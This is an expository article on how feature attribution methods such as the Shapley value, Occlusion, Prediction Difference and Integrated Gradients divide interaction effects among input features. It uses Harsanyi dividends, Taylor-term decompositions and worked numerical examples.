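# How attribution methods share out interaction effects: Taylor-interaction and Harsanyi-dividend accounts

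## The problem of dividing a joint effect among features

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes a list of input features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, often a score for one possible answer. An attribution method assigns each feature a number, called its attribution, for its contribution to that output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a lender, where the attributions for an applicant show how much each feature influenced the lending decision.

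Attributions have practical uses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, mention a doctor who checks which part of a medical image led to a prediction, and a developer who looks for faults in a network or tries to extract rules from it. Many methods now compute attributions from quite different starting points, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction. Much of the difference comes from features that affect the output together.

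### Baselines and masked outputs

To say that a feature contributed something, we need a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A feature usually can't be left out of a neural network's input, since every pixel, for example, has some value. Many methods therefore use a baseline, a reference input whose values stand for absent features. For images this is often a completely black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that normally encode a word. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself and can be read without reference to the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) concede in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that a model may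 have no input that represents the absence of its features, and that baseline attributions may then be the wrong tool.

Given a baseline, a feature can be switched off by replacing its actual value with its baseline value. The masked output for a set of features is the model's output when those features keep their actual values and all others are switched off. A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ masked outputs. Computing them all is feasible for ten features but not for the 10,000 pixels of a small image, so practical methods have to sample or take shortcuts.

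A function of two features is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1^2x_2$$

The input to explain is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. There are four masked outputs.

| Features present | Values the model receives | Masked output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | 2 |
| both | (1, 1) | 9 |

The output is 9 and the baseline output is 0, so there are 9 units to account for.

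### An effect that belongs to no single feature

With $x_2$ at baseline, $x_1$ moves the output from 0 to 1. This is the independent effect of $x_1$, the change that a feature causes while all other features stay at baseline. The independent effect of $x_2$ is 2, so the two independent effects add up to 3. The other 6 units are the interaction effect of the pair. They come from the term $6x_1^2x_2$, which is zero when either feature is zero.

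Larger models have effects of this kind too, often among more than two features. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a classifier that scores how much a scene looks like a study room. A book adds 3 to the score by itself. A desk, a lamp and a book together add a further 2, which disappears if any of the three is missing. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give an example from a real language model, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" alone pushed the score down. Its contribution became positive once they counted its share of its interactions with other words, and the strong positive pairs were "bad"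 with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable". This fits English usage, where "but" can reverse the sentiment of what came before. Interaction effects can also be negative, when two features carry much the same information and add less together than the sum of what each adds alone.

One way to divide the interaction effect of 6 is to switch the features on one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in output. If $x_1$ goes first, the output goes from 0 to 1 to 9, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 8. If $x_2$ goes first, the output goes from 0 to 2 to 9, so $x_2$ gets 2 and $x_1$ gets 7. Whichever feature comes second gets the whole interaction effect, but the model receives both values at once, so nothing in it fixes an order.

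Removing features from the full input does no better. Without $x_1$ the output drops from 9 to 2, a loss of 7; without $x_2$ it drops from 9 to 1, a loss of 8. These losses add up to 15, which is 6 more than the 9 to be explained. Each removal destroys the interaction effect, so the sum includes it twice.

Economists knew of this problem well before anyone tried to explain neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, several players use a common service and have to divide its cost, even though part of that cost comes from their joint use. Sundararajan and Najmi match the model to the cost function, the features to the players, and the attributions to the players' shares of the cost. Much of the theory of attribution comes directly from the cost-sharing literature.

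One requirement carried over from game theory is that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output. This property is called completeness in work on attribution and efficiency in game theory. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives an attribution a definite meaning, since a score of 4 then stands for 4 units of the change in output. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, completeness matters most when people use the model's numerical output, such as an estimated insurance premium, and less when only the top-ranked answer counts.

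Completeness rules out some simple attribution methods. Suppose a one-feature network's output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at the input is zero. A method that uses only that slope would therefore assign the feature 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires. In the two-feature example, however, completeness doesn't determine how to split the interaction effect. If $x_1$ receives its individual effect of 1 plus any part $s$ of the interaction effect, and $x_2$ receives its individual effect of 2 plus the remaining $6 - s$, the total is 9 for every value of $s$.

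### Two methods and two rankings

Attribution methods fall into three broad families. Gradient-based methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Masking methods, often called perturbation-based methods, replace features with baseline values and measure how the output changes. Back-propagation methods pass the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share.

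Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a gradient-based method. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that the feature has travelled. The Shapley value is a masking method. It goes back to a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, and it averages the changes in output that a feature causes when it joins different sets of other features. Applied to the function above, with the same input and the same baseline, the two methods give these attributions:

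| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Both attributions satisfy completeness, but they rank the features in opposite order.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both hard to dismiss, because each has a uniqueness theorem, a proof that no other method in some class has a certain list of desirable properties. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and always treats interchangeable features alike. They add that the Shapley value meets all the same conditions if one allows averages over several paths. Their example is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the feature that limits the result,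 while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. They write that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

Such disagreement is common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlation fell below 0.5 between methods that users widely treat as interchangeable (identical rankings would score 1). The taxonomy also warns against reading too much into such figures, since many of the comparisons are between methods that compute different quantities, sometimes with different baselines. In the two-feature example, at least, a difference in baselines cannot explain the disagreement. Practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) said they regard a change in the order of features as disagreement,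 along with different top features and opposite signs.

### The same effects, shared differently

Deng and colleagues offer a general explanation for such conflicts. They claim that fourteen well-known methods, four of them gradient-based, six back-propagation and four masking methods, all work with the same independent and interaction effects and differ in how they share them out. Earlier attempts at a common framework had covered between four and six methods, by their count. The claim starts from a way of writing the output:

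$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_{j} \psi(j) + \sum_{S} J(S)$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, $\psi(j)$ is the independent effect of feature $j$, and $J(S)$ is the interaction effect of a set $S$ of two or more features. In the two-feature example this reads $9 = 0 + 1 + 2 + 6$. The attribution $a_i$ of feature $i$ is then a weighted sum of the same pieces:

$$a_i = \sum_{j} w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{S} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

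Each weight is the fraction of an effect that the method gives to feature $i$, and the weights together form the method's sharing rule. The equation does not require these fractions to be sensible. Deng and colleagues find that some methods leave part of an interaction effect undistributed, and others give part of it to features outside the set that produced it.

If the claim is correct, we can explain why two methods disagree by comparing two sets of fractions. How much this explains depends on how the effects are defined, and there are four main accounts of them. The first uses Harsanyi dividends, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, which compute the interaction effect of a set of features from only the model's outputs on masked inputs. Deng and colleagues use Taylor interactions, expanding the model into a sum of powers of the features' distances from the baseline and sorting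 the terms by the features that occur in them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe each joint effect by a synergy function, which depends on the features in a set and is zero whenever one of them is at baseline. The fourth account, functional decomposition, comes from statistics and splits the whole model into functions of one feature, of two features and so on. Fumagalli and colleagues build on it, as does *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), though the latter framework covers only methods that remove features, which excludes Integrated Gradients.

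The four accounts agree on the size of each effect when there is a single fixed baseline and the model's Taylor series represents it exactly. Deng and colleagues prove that the Taylor terms of a set of features sum to its Harsanyi dividend, and Fumagalli and colleagues equate both the Taylor totals and the synergy functions with the effects in their own decomposition. In the example, all four accounts would give an interaction effect of 6.

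A Harsanyi dividend is a single number, whereas a Taylor expansion or a synergy function also keeps the algebraic form of the interaction, such as $6x_1^2x_2$. It is debatable whether a fair division should take that form into account. Researchers also disagree about whether one sharing rule can be the right one. Deng and colleagues propose principles that a faithful method has to satisfy and test fourteen attribution methods against them, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist and would choose according to the purpose. Fumagalli and colleagues put more weight on how a feature's absence is defined. An absent feature can be set to a baseline value, or the model's output can be averaged over values that the feature takes in the data. This choice changes the effects themselves before any method divides them.

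A more practical doubt is whether the Taylor account applies to trained networks. A Taylor series needs derivatives of every order, which networks built from ReLU units lack, because these units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning about a smooth approximation to such networks. For their experimental check, they trained only networks with smooth sigmoid units and simple polynomial models.

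## Harsanyi dividends and the equal split of the Shapley value

The oldest of the four accounts comes from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set of players and a function $v$ that gives every group of players, or coalition, a worth. The problem is to divide the worth of the whole group among its members. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) defines a coalition's worth as the least it can gain without the other players. When the players are features, the worth $v(S)$ of a set $S$ is its masked output minus the baseline output.

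In *A value for n-person games*, Shapley (1953) asked what having to play a given game is worth to a player. He took some assumptions from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: utility is objective and transferable between players, the players cooperate, and the worths of the coalitions represent the game adequately. The last assumption matters most for attribution, because it implies that two models with the same masked outputs must receive the same attributions, however else they differ. Dehez adds that Shapley's requirements make his value more of a norm for dividing the gains than a forecast of what players will get. Only the norm applies to attribution, since features have no expectations.

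### The dividend of a set

In 1959 Harsanyi proposed that each coalition should give its members a dividend, the part of its worth that the smaller coalitions within it do not account for. He returned to the subject in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). As Hart notes in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Harsanyi was studying a harder class of games, in which players cannot freely transfer utility to one another. A model's output is a single number, so this difficulty does not arise for attribution.

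The definition is recursive. The empty set has a dividend of zero, and for every other set

$$\Delta(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} \Delta(T)$$

where the sum runs over all subsets of $S$ except $S$ itself. The dividend of a single feature is its independent effect, and the dividend of a larger set is its interaction effect. In the running example, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1^2x_2$, the dividends are 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and $9 - 1 - 2 = 6$ for the pair.

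We can also compute a dividend directly from the worths, without working up through the smaller sets:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. For three features, the dividend is the worth of all three, minus the worths of the three pairs, plus the worths of the three single features. In the study-room example, the book, desk and lamp together score 5. Each pair that includes the book scores 3, and the desk and lamp as a pair score 0. Alone, the book scores 3 and the desk and lamp each score 0. The dividend of the three is $5 - (3+3+0) + (3+0+0) = 2$, which is the joint effect given earlier.

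The signs alternate so that the dividends of smaller sets cancel. The worth of three features contains the dividend of each single feature once. Each feature is in two of the pairs, so subtracting the worths of the pairs removes its dividend twice, and adding the worths of the single features puts it back once, for a net count of $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$. In general, the dividend of a subset with $k$ fewer features than $S$ appears with a total weight of $(1-1)^k$, which is zero unless $k = 0$, so only the dividend of $S$ itself remains.

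### Why no other set function rebuilds the masked outputs

If we move the sum in the recursive definition to the other side, we get

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \Delta(T)$$

The worth of any set is the sum of the dividends of its subsets, and dividends are the only numbers that reproduce every masked output in this way. Suppose another function $g$ also had this property. For a set with one feature, the sum contains only $g$ of that feature, so $g$ must equal the feature's worth, which is its dividend. For a pair, the values of $g$ for the two single features are already known, so the equation leaves one possible value for the pair. The same argument works for sets of three features, then four, and so on. With $n$ features there are $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, and each gives one equation that determines one unknown.

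The dividends and the worths contain the same information. The equation also supports Harsanyi's reading of the dividends as payments, because each coalition's worth is exactly enough to pay all the dividends that arise inside it.

### Unanimity games

Dehez traces the decomposition behind the dividends to Shapley's 1953 paper, which builds every game from very simple ones. In the unanimity game on a set $T$, a coalition has a worth of 1 if it includes all members of $T$, and 0 otherwise. Writing $u_T$ for this game, we can express any game as

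$$v = \sum_{T} \Delta(T)\, u_T$$

Each dividend is the weight of one unanimity game in the mixture. In the running example, the weights are 1 for the game on $x_1$, 2 for the game on $x_2$, and 6 for the game that is nonzero only if both features are present.

Some models give a pure unanimity game, such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$, on which Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree. Either feature alone gives 0 and both together give 1, so the worths are the same for both features, although one input is three times the other.

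Dividends can be negative. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 5 when it detects either or both of two cues. Each cue has a dividend of 5, and the pair has a dividend of $5 - 5 - 5 = -5$. The model follows an OR rule, but the decomposition represents it as two separate effects and a penalty that applies when both cues are present. This correctly accounts for the masked outputs, but a reader could easily misunderstand it by taking each dividend for a separate mechanism in the model.

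### Proof of the equal split

The Shapley value averages the changes that a feature causes over all $n!$ orders in which we can switch the features on. Suppose that the features in a set $P$ are already on when feature $i$ joins. Since each worth is a sum of dividends, the change is

$$v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) = \sum_{T \subseteq P \cup \{i\},\; i \in T} \Delta(T)$$

Feature $i$ receives the dividends of exactly those sets that it completes. In any one order, then, the whole dividend of a set goes to whichever of its members comes last. Each member of a set $S$ comes last in the same number of orders, a fraction $1/|S|$ of the total. On average, each member receives that fraction of the dividend:

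$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}$$

In the running example, $x_1$ gets $1 + 6/2 = 4$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + 6/2 = 5$, which are the Shapley values given earlier. In the study room example, the book gets $3 + 2/3$, and the desk and the lamp get $2/3$ each.

The same formula also follows from axioms, which explain why the split is equal. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites four axioms and notes that only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. Efficiency is the game-theoretic name for completeness. The dummy axiom gives a feature that never interacts with others only its independent effect. Linearity requires the attributions for the sum of two models to equal the sum of their attributions. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that contribute equally to every set.

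Consider a game with a single dividend of 6 on the set $\{x_1,x_2\}$, and a third feature outside the set. The dummy axiom gives the third feature 0, efficiency requires $x_1$ and $x_2$ to share the full 6, and symmetry gives them 3 each. Linearity lets us treat any other game as a sum of such games. Without symmetry, we would still know which features share each dividend and that they share all of it, but not in what proportions.

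Giving up linearity instead doesn't remove the equal split. Game theorists have shown that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry and makes each player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, the changes in worth the player causes by joining each coalition.

### Unequal shares

Suppose we keep efficiency, the dummy axiom and linearity, and replace symmetry with a weaker condition called positivity: if no dividend is negative, no feature may receive a negative attribution. Each member of a set then receives a fixed fraction of the set's dividend. The fractions cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and they may differ from one set to the next. In symbols,

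$$a_i = \sum_{S \ni i} p_{S,i}\, \Delta(S), \qquad p_{S,i} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i \in S} p_{S,i} = 1$$

In *The Harsanyi Set for Cooperative TU-Games*, Vasil'ev and van der Laan (2001) study the set of all payoffs that such distributions can produce. They call it the Harsanyi set and characterise it with six axioms. Vasil'ev had already written about it in Russian in the 1970s, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen reached it independently in 1977. They called it the selectope, after selectors, which are rules that pick one member of each coalition to receive its whole dividend. In *The selectope for cooperative games*, Derks, Haller and Peters define the selectope as the set of all weighted averages of the payoffs that selectors produce.

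The running example has only one dividend to share, of 6 units. A selector gives all of it to either $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the Harsanyi set is the line segment between the two resulting attributions.

| Rule for the dividend of 6 | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to $x_1$ | 6 | 0 | (7, 2) |
| Weights 2 to 1 | 4 | 2 | (5, 4) |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | (4, 5) |
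| In proportion to independent effects | 2 | 4 | (3, 6) |
| All to $x_2$ | 0 | 6 | (1, 8) |

Splitting a dividend 2 to 1 gives a weighted Shapley value. Each feature $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$, and its share of every dividend is $w_i$ divided by the sum of the weights in the set. Dehez writes that Shapley allowed for such weights in 1953, to cover differences between players that the game leaves out. Kalai and Samet later supplied axioms for these values in *On weighted Shapley values* (1987). With weights of 2 and 1, the result $(5,4)$ equals the Integrated Gradients attribution for this function because of the exponent of $x_1$, which the dividend does not record.

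Weights can also come from the game itself. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) uses each player's stand-alone worth, so a feature with twice the independent effect of another gets twice the share of every joint effect between them. This rule is not linear. For example, a second model with independent effects of 2 and 1 and no interaction has attributions $(2,1)$. Adding these to the $(3,6)$ of the running example gives $(5,7)$. But the sum of the two models has independent effects of 3 and 3 and a joint effect of 6, so the proportional rule gives $(6,6)$. Someone explaining an ensemble, a model that adds or averages the outputs of several others, would therefore get different attributions depending on whether they explained the whole model or combined the explanations of its parts. The rule is also undefined when the weights add up to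 zero, which can happen when independent effects have opposite signs.

Fixed weights are a strong restriction once there are three or more features, because the ratio between any two features' shares must be the same in every set that contains both. Dehez describes the restriction in terms of the largest set. If the shares there are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two features must divide their own joint effect in the ratio 3 to 2. Distributions in the Harsanyi set need not obey this, or even correspond to an order of arrival. For example, a selector could give the dividend of $\{x_1,x_2\}$ to $x_1$, that of $\{x_2,x_3\}$ to $x_2$ and that of $\{x_1,x_3\}$ to $x_3$. For an order to produce this, $x_1$ would have to come after $x_2$, $x_2$ after $x_3$ and $x_3$ after $x_1$, which is impossible.

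Derks, van der Laan and Vasilev (2006) explain in *Characterizations of the random order values by Harsanyi payoff vectors* that all averages over orders lie within the Harsanyi set. So anyone who switches features on in a preferred order, or averages over orders with unequal probabilities, also shares out dividends.

Economists often narrow the choice by requiring stability, meaning that no coalition receives less than its own worth. The stable allocations form the core. According to Dehez, the core and the Harsanyi set coincide when no dividend is negative, so stability does not narrow the choice in that case. The running example has no negative dividends. Every row of the table gives $x_1$ at least 1 and $x_2$ at least 2, so every row is stable.

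### Symmetry when the players are features

The best argument for equal shares starts from the unanimity game, where exchanging two members of the set leaves every masked output the same. The masked outputs therefore give no reason to assign one member more, and an unequal split needs information from somewhere else. If the person writing the explanation supplies the weights, the attributions partly reflect that person's opinions, so an auditor who wants to know what the model did has good reason to refuse those weights.

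Equal shares also mean that any two features gain equally from each other's presence. In the running example, the attribution of $x_1$ rises from 1 to 4 when $x_2$ is included, and the attribution of $x_2$ rises from 2 to 5 when $x_1$ is included, so each gains 3. Game theorists call this property balanced contributions, and together with efficiency it determines the Shapley value.

One objection is that a model is more than its masked outputs. Shapley could assume that worths describe a game adequately, but the worths of a model with two features are its outputs at only four points. At the input $(1,1)$, replacing $6x_1^2x_2$ with $6x_1x_2^2$ changes none of these outputs, so the Shapley value stays at $(4,5)$. Yet inside the square formed by the four points, the two models differ wherever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unequal. In the original model, a 1% rise in $x_1$ changes the joint term about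 twice as much as a 1% rise in $x_2$. Someone who thinks this difference should count will consider the two features asymmetric and see no reason for equal shares. The information needed for an unequal split is in the model and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Another objection is that the equal split depends on how we divide the input into features. Suppose that the words "not" and "enjoyable" have a joint effect of 6 on a sentiment score and no effects of their own, so each word gets 3. Now let the model's software split "enjoyable" into two pieces that have an effect only when both are present along with "not". The joint effect of 6 is then shared among three features, and each gets 2. The word "enjoyable" now gets 4 in total and "not" gets 2, although the sentence and the score haven't changed. Giving each piece a weight of one half, and "not" a weight of one, would restore the original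 split. In economics, too, a player may stand for a group of people, and this is one of the usual reasons for using weights.

Symmetry is a convincing reason to reject arbitrary weights, but a much weaker reason to reject weights that follow from the model's formula or from the way the input was divided. The equal split also depends heavily on whether a pixel, a patch or a whole object counts as one player, which symmetry does not determine.

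### Dividends in neural networks

The group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University brought dividends into the study of neural networks on a large scale. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, mention more than fifteen of the group's papers on game-theoretic interactions within three years. They read each dividend as an AND relationship. For example, a network that recognises a dog's face may combine three image regions, and the joint effect disappears if any of them is masked. In a network that classified three-dimensional shapes, they found that a motorbike's light and front wheel usually had a positive joint effect, while its front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually had a negative one.

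Each of these shapes consisted of 2,500 points. To keep the pictures simple, the researchers treated each labelled part, such as a wheel, as a single feature. This is sensible, but choices like this affect an equal split.

Ren and colleagues (2021) present the decomposition as a three-layer causal graph. The first-layer nodes record which features are present. Each second-layer node represents a set of features and switches on only when all of them are present. The third layer is the output, which sums the dividends of the sets that are switched on. Ren and colleagues prove that the graph reproduces the network's output on all $2^n$ masked inputs, and that the Shapley value divides each set's dividend equally among its features.

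The claim of reproduction is true, but it tells us little about networks in particular. The uniqueness proof above assumed nothing about $v$, so a graph built the same way would reproduce an untrained network or a table of random numbers. Evidence that a trained network works through such patterns has to come from elsewhere, and the group looks for it in sparsity, the finding that only a few dividends are large.

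The size of a dividend also depends on the scale of the output. For classifiers, Ren and Gao use the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the baseline probability is 0.5 and each of two features adds 1 to the log-odds, with no interaction. The probability is about 0.73 with either feature and 0.88 with both. Measured in probability, the pair has a dividend of $0.88 - 0.73 - 0.73 + 0.5 = -0.08$, which comes entirely from the change of scale.

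Ren and Gao support the dividend as a measure by stating that it satisfies seven desirable properties from game theory, including efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry. The axioms for the Shapley value use these names too, but for properties of attributions rather than dividends. Symmetry of dividends means that if two features contribute equally to every set, adding either one to the same group of other features gives the same dividend. This follows from the alternating sum and concerns the size of a joint effect, so it would still hold if we gave the whole of every joint effect to one feature. To justify equal shares, the group relies on the axioms of the Shapley value, from which Ren and Zhou conclude that the Shapley value allocates attributions fairly. That conclusion requires the symmetry axiom for attributions, so it is open to both objections to treating features as interchangeable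 players.

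## Taylor terms and the sharing rules of gradient and masking methods

Dividends depend only on a model's outputs at the masked inputs. Gradient-based methods also use the slopes between those inputs, so an account that covers them needs more detail. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) replaced the model with its Taylor series and worked out how seven methods share the terms, leaving the Shapley value for later work. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) extended the account to fourteen methods, including the Shapley value. The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues, published in a journal in 2024, also covers fourteen, but replaces a back-propagation method averaged over several baselines with Prediction Difference. The two earlier papers mostly expand the model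 around the input and the 2023 paper mostly around the baseline, which affects some of the sharing rules.

### Terms and degree vectors

A Taylor series rebuilds a function from its derivatives at one point. For a single feature and a baseline $b$,

$$f(x) = f(b) + f'(b)(x-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(b)(x-b)^2 + \dots$$

For a function such as $e^x$, the sum comes as close to the true value as we like if we add enough terms. With several features, the series also contains products of their distances from the baseline. We can label each term by its degree vector $\kappa = (\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_n)$, which lists the exponent of every feature:

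$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1! \cdots \kappa_n!} \cdot \frac{\partial^{K} f(b)}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1} \cdots \partial x_n^{\kappa_n}} \cdot (x_1-b_1)^{\kappa_1} \cdots (x_n-b_n)^{\kappa_n}$$

Here $K = \kappa_1 + \dots + \kappa_n$ is the total degree of the term, and a feature with exponent 0 does not occur in it.

The running example, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1^2x_2$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, is already a polynomial, so we can read off its Taylor terms. The terms with degree vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$ have the values 1, 2 and 6. The formula gives the same result. For $(2,1)$, differentiating twice in $x_1$ and once in $x_2$ gives 12, and dividing by $2! \cdot 1!$ gives 6.

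A term is independent if only one feature has a non-zero exponent, so $x_1^3$ is an independent term. A term with two or more features is an interaction term. Deng and colleagues give the example of a term in a face-recognition network that contains the eye squared, the nose and the mouth. If we set any one of the three to its baseline value, its distance from the baseline is zero, so the whole term is zero. The independent effect $\psi(i)$ is the sum of all terms that contain only feature $i$, and the interaction effect $J(S)$ is the sum of all terms whose features are exactly the set $S$.

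Most functions have infinitely many Taylor terms. With the same input and baseline, $e^{x_1+x_2}$ has a term worth $\frac{1}{a!\,b!}$ for every pair of exponents $a$ and $b$. The independent terms of $x_1$ add up to $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} + \dots = e - 1$, about 1.72, as do those of $x_2$. The interaction terms add up to $(e-1)^2$, about 2.95. These three sums and the baseline output of 1 add up to $e^2$, about 7.39, which is the output at $(1,1)$.

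### Why the terms of a set add up to its dividend

To prove that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend, we can follow a single term as we mask features. Suppose the features in a set $T$ keep their values and all others go to baseline. The derivative in the term belongs to the baseline point, so masking leaves it alone and changes only the distances. If the term contains a masked feature, one of its factors becomes zero and the term vanishes. Otherwise it keeps its full value. The terms that survive are those whose features all lie in $T$, which gives

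$$f(x_T) = f(b) + \sum_{S \subseteq T} J(S)$$

for every set $T$, where $x_T$ is the masked input and $J$ of a single feature stands for its independent effect. Dividends satisfy the same equation, and no other set function does, so the two must be equal.

For $e^{x_1+x_2}$, the four masked outputs are 1, $e$, $e$ and $e^2$. The dividend of the pair is $e^2 - e - e + 1 = (e-1)^2$, which equals the sum of the infinitely many interaction terms.

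The proof requires the series to equal the model at every masked input; a good approximation near the baseline is not enough. Where this holds, we can compute the total of a set's terms, which is its dividend, from a few outputs without taking derivatives. But we cannot recover the individual terms from that total. For example, at the input $(1,1)$, $3x_1x_2 + 3x_1^5x_2^2$ and $6x_1^2x_2$ both have a dividend of 6.

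### Masking methods

Each masking method is linear, meaning that its attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of its attributions for the individual functions. We can therefore find its sharing rule by applying it to one Taylor term at a time and adding the results. Deng and colleagues get the same rules by expanding the whole series in each proof.

Occlusion-1 sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the rest of the input as it is, and takes the drop in output as that feature's attribution. Removing a feature from a term that contains it destroys the whole term, and removing any other feature does nothing to it. So every feature in the term receives the term's full value:

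$$a_i = \psi(i) + \sum_{S \ni i} J(S)$$

where the sum runs over sets of two or more features. In the running example $x_1$ gets $1 + 6 = 7$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + 6 = 8$, the two losses from the first section. In the study-room example the book gets $3 + 2 = 5$ and the desk and the lamp get 2 each. That makes 9 for an output of 5, because the method gives out the joint effect three times. In general it gives out the dividend of a set once for each of its members.

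This repetition can also make attributions too small. In the classifier with two interchangeable cues, each cue has a dividend of 5 and the pair has a dividend of $-5$. Occlusion-1 therefore gives each cue $5 - 5 = 0$, even though removing both would lower the score by 5. Someone who saw only the occlusion scores would conclude that neither cue mattered.

Occlusion-patch masks a whole block of pixels and assigns the drop in output to each pixel in the block. Masking the block removes every term that contains at least one of its pixels, so each pixel gets the full value of all those terms. A pixel therefore wrongly receives the independent effects of its neighbours in the block, as well as interactions that do not include it, between a neighbour and a distant pixel. If the book and the desk of the study-room example are in one patch and the lamp is in another, the desk gets 5, including the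 3 that the book adds alone. If both features of the running example share a patch, each gets 9.

Prediction Difference averages Occlusion-1 over many baseline values. It draws the values for a feature from a distribution, such as the one that the feature follows given the rest of the input. Each draw produces its own series and therefore its own list of effects. Suppose the baseline in the running example is $(0,0)$ half of the time and $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$ the other half. Around $(\frac{1}{2},\frac{1}{2})$ the output at the baseline is 2.25, and the term $6x_1^2x_2$ breaks up into several smaller ones:

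| Degree vector | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1.75 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 6 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 9 | 6.75 |

With the second baseline, the independent effects are 2.75 and 1.75, and the pair adds 2.25. Occlusion-1 gives $(5,4)$ there and $(7,8)$ at the first baseline, so Prediction Difference gives $(6,6)$. Deng and colleagues state the rule assuming that all features have the same baseline value in each draw, but the attributions do not depend on this assumption. The terms that contain $x_i$ always add up to $f(x)$ minus the output with only $x_i$ set to its baseline, and this difference does not involve the other features' baseline values.

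As proved in the previous section, the Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its set. Masking removes or keeps all Taylor terms of a set together, so the equal split applies to each term separately. Each feature in $S$ therefore gets $1/|S|$ of every term whose features are the set $S$, regardless of the exponents.

### Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves all features from baseline to input together, along a straight line:

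$$a_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

To see what it does with a single term $I(\kappa)$, we multiply every distance by $\alpha$, the fraction of the path covered so far. The slope of the term in $x_i$ brings down the exponent $\kappa_i$ as a factor and lowers that exponent by one. Multiplying by the full distance $x_i - b_i$ restores the lost factor, and $K-1$ factors of $\alpha$ remain:

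$$\int_0^1 \kappa_i\, \alpha^{K-1} I(\kappa)\, d\alpha = \frac{\kappa_i}{K}\, I(\kappa)$$

Each feature receives a share of the term proportional to its degree. An independent term goes entirely to its one feature, because $\kappa_i = K$. The shares of an interaction term add up to 1, so the method satisfies completeness. In the running example, $x_1$ has degree 2 and $x_2$ degree 1 in the interaction term, so $x_1$ gets $1 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot 6 = 5$ and $x_2$ gets $2 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 6 = 4$.

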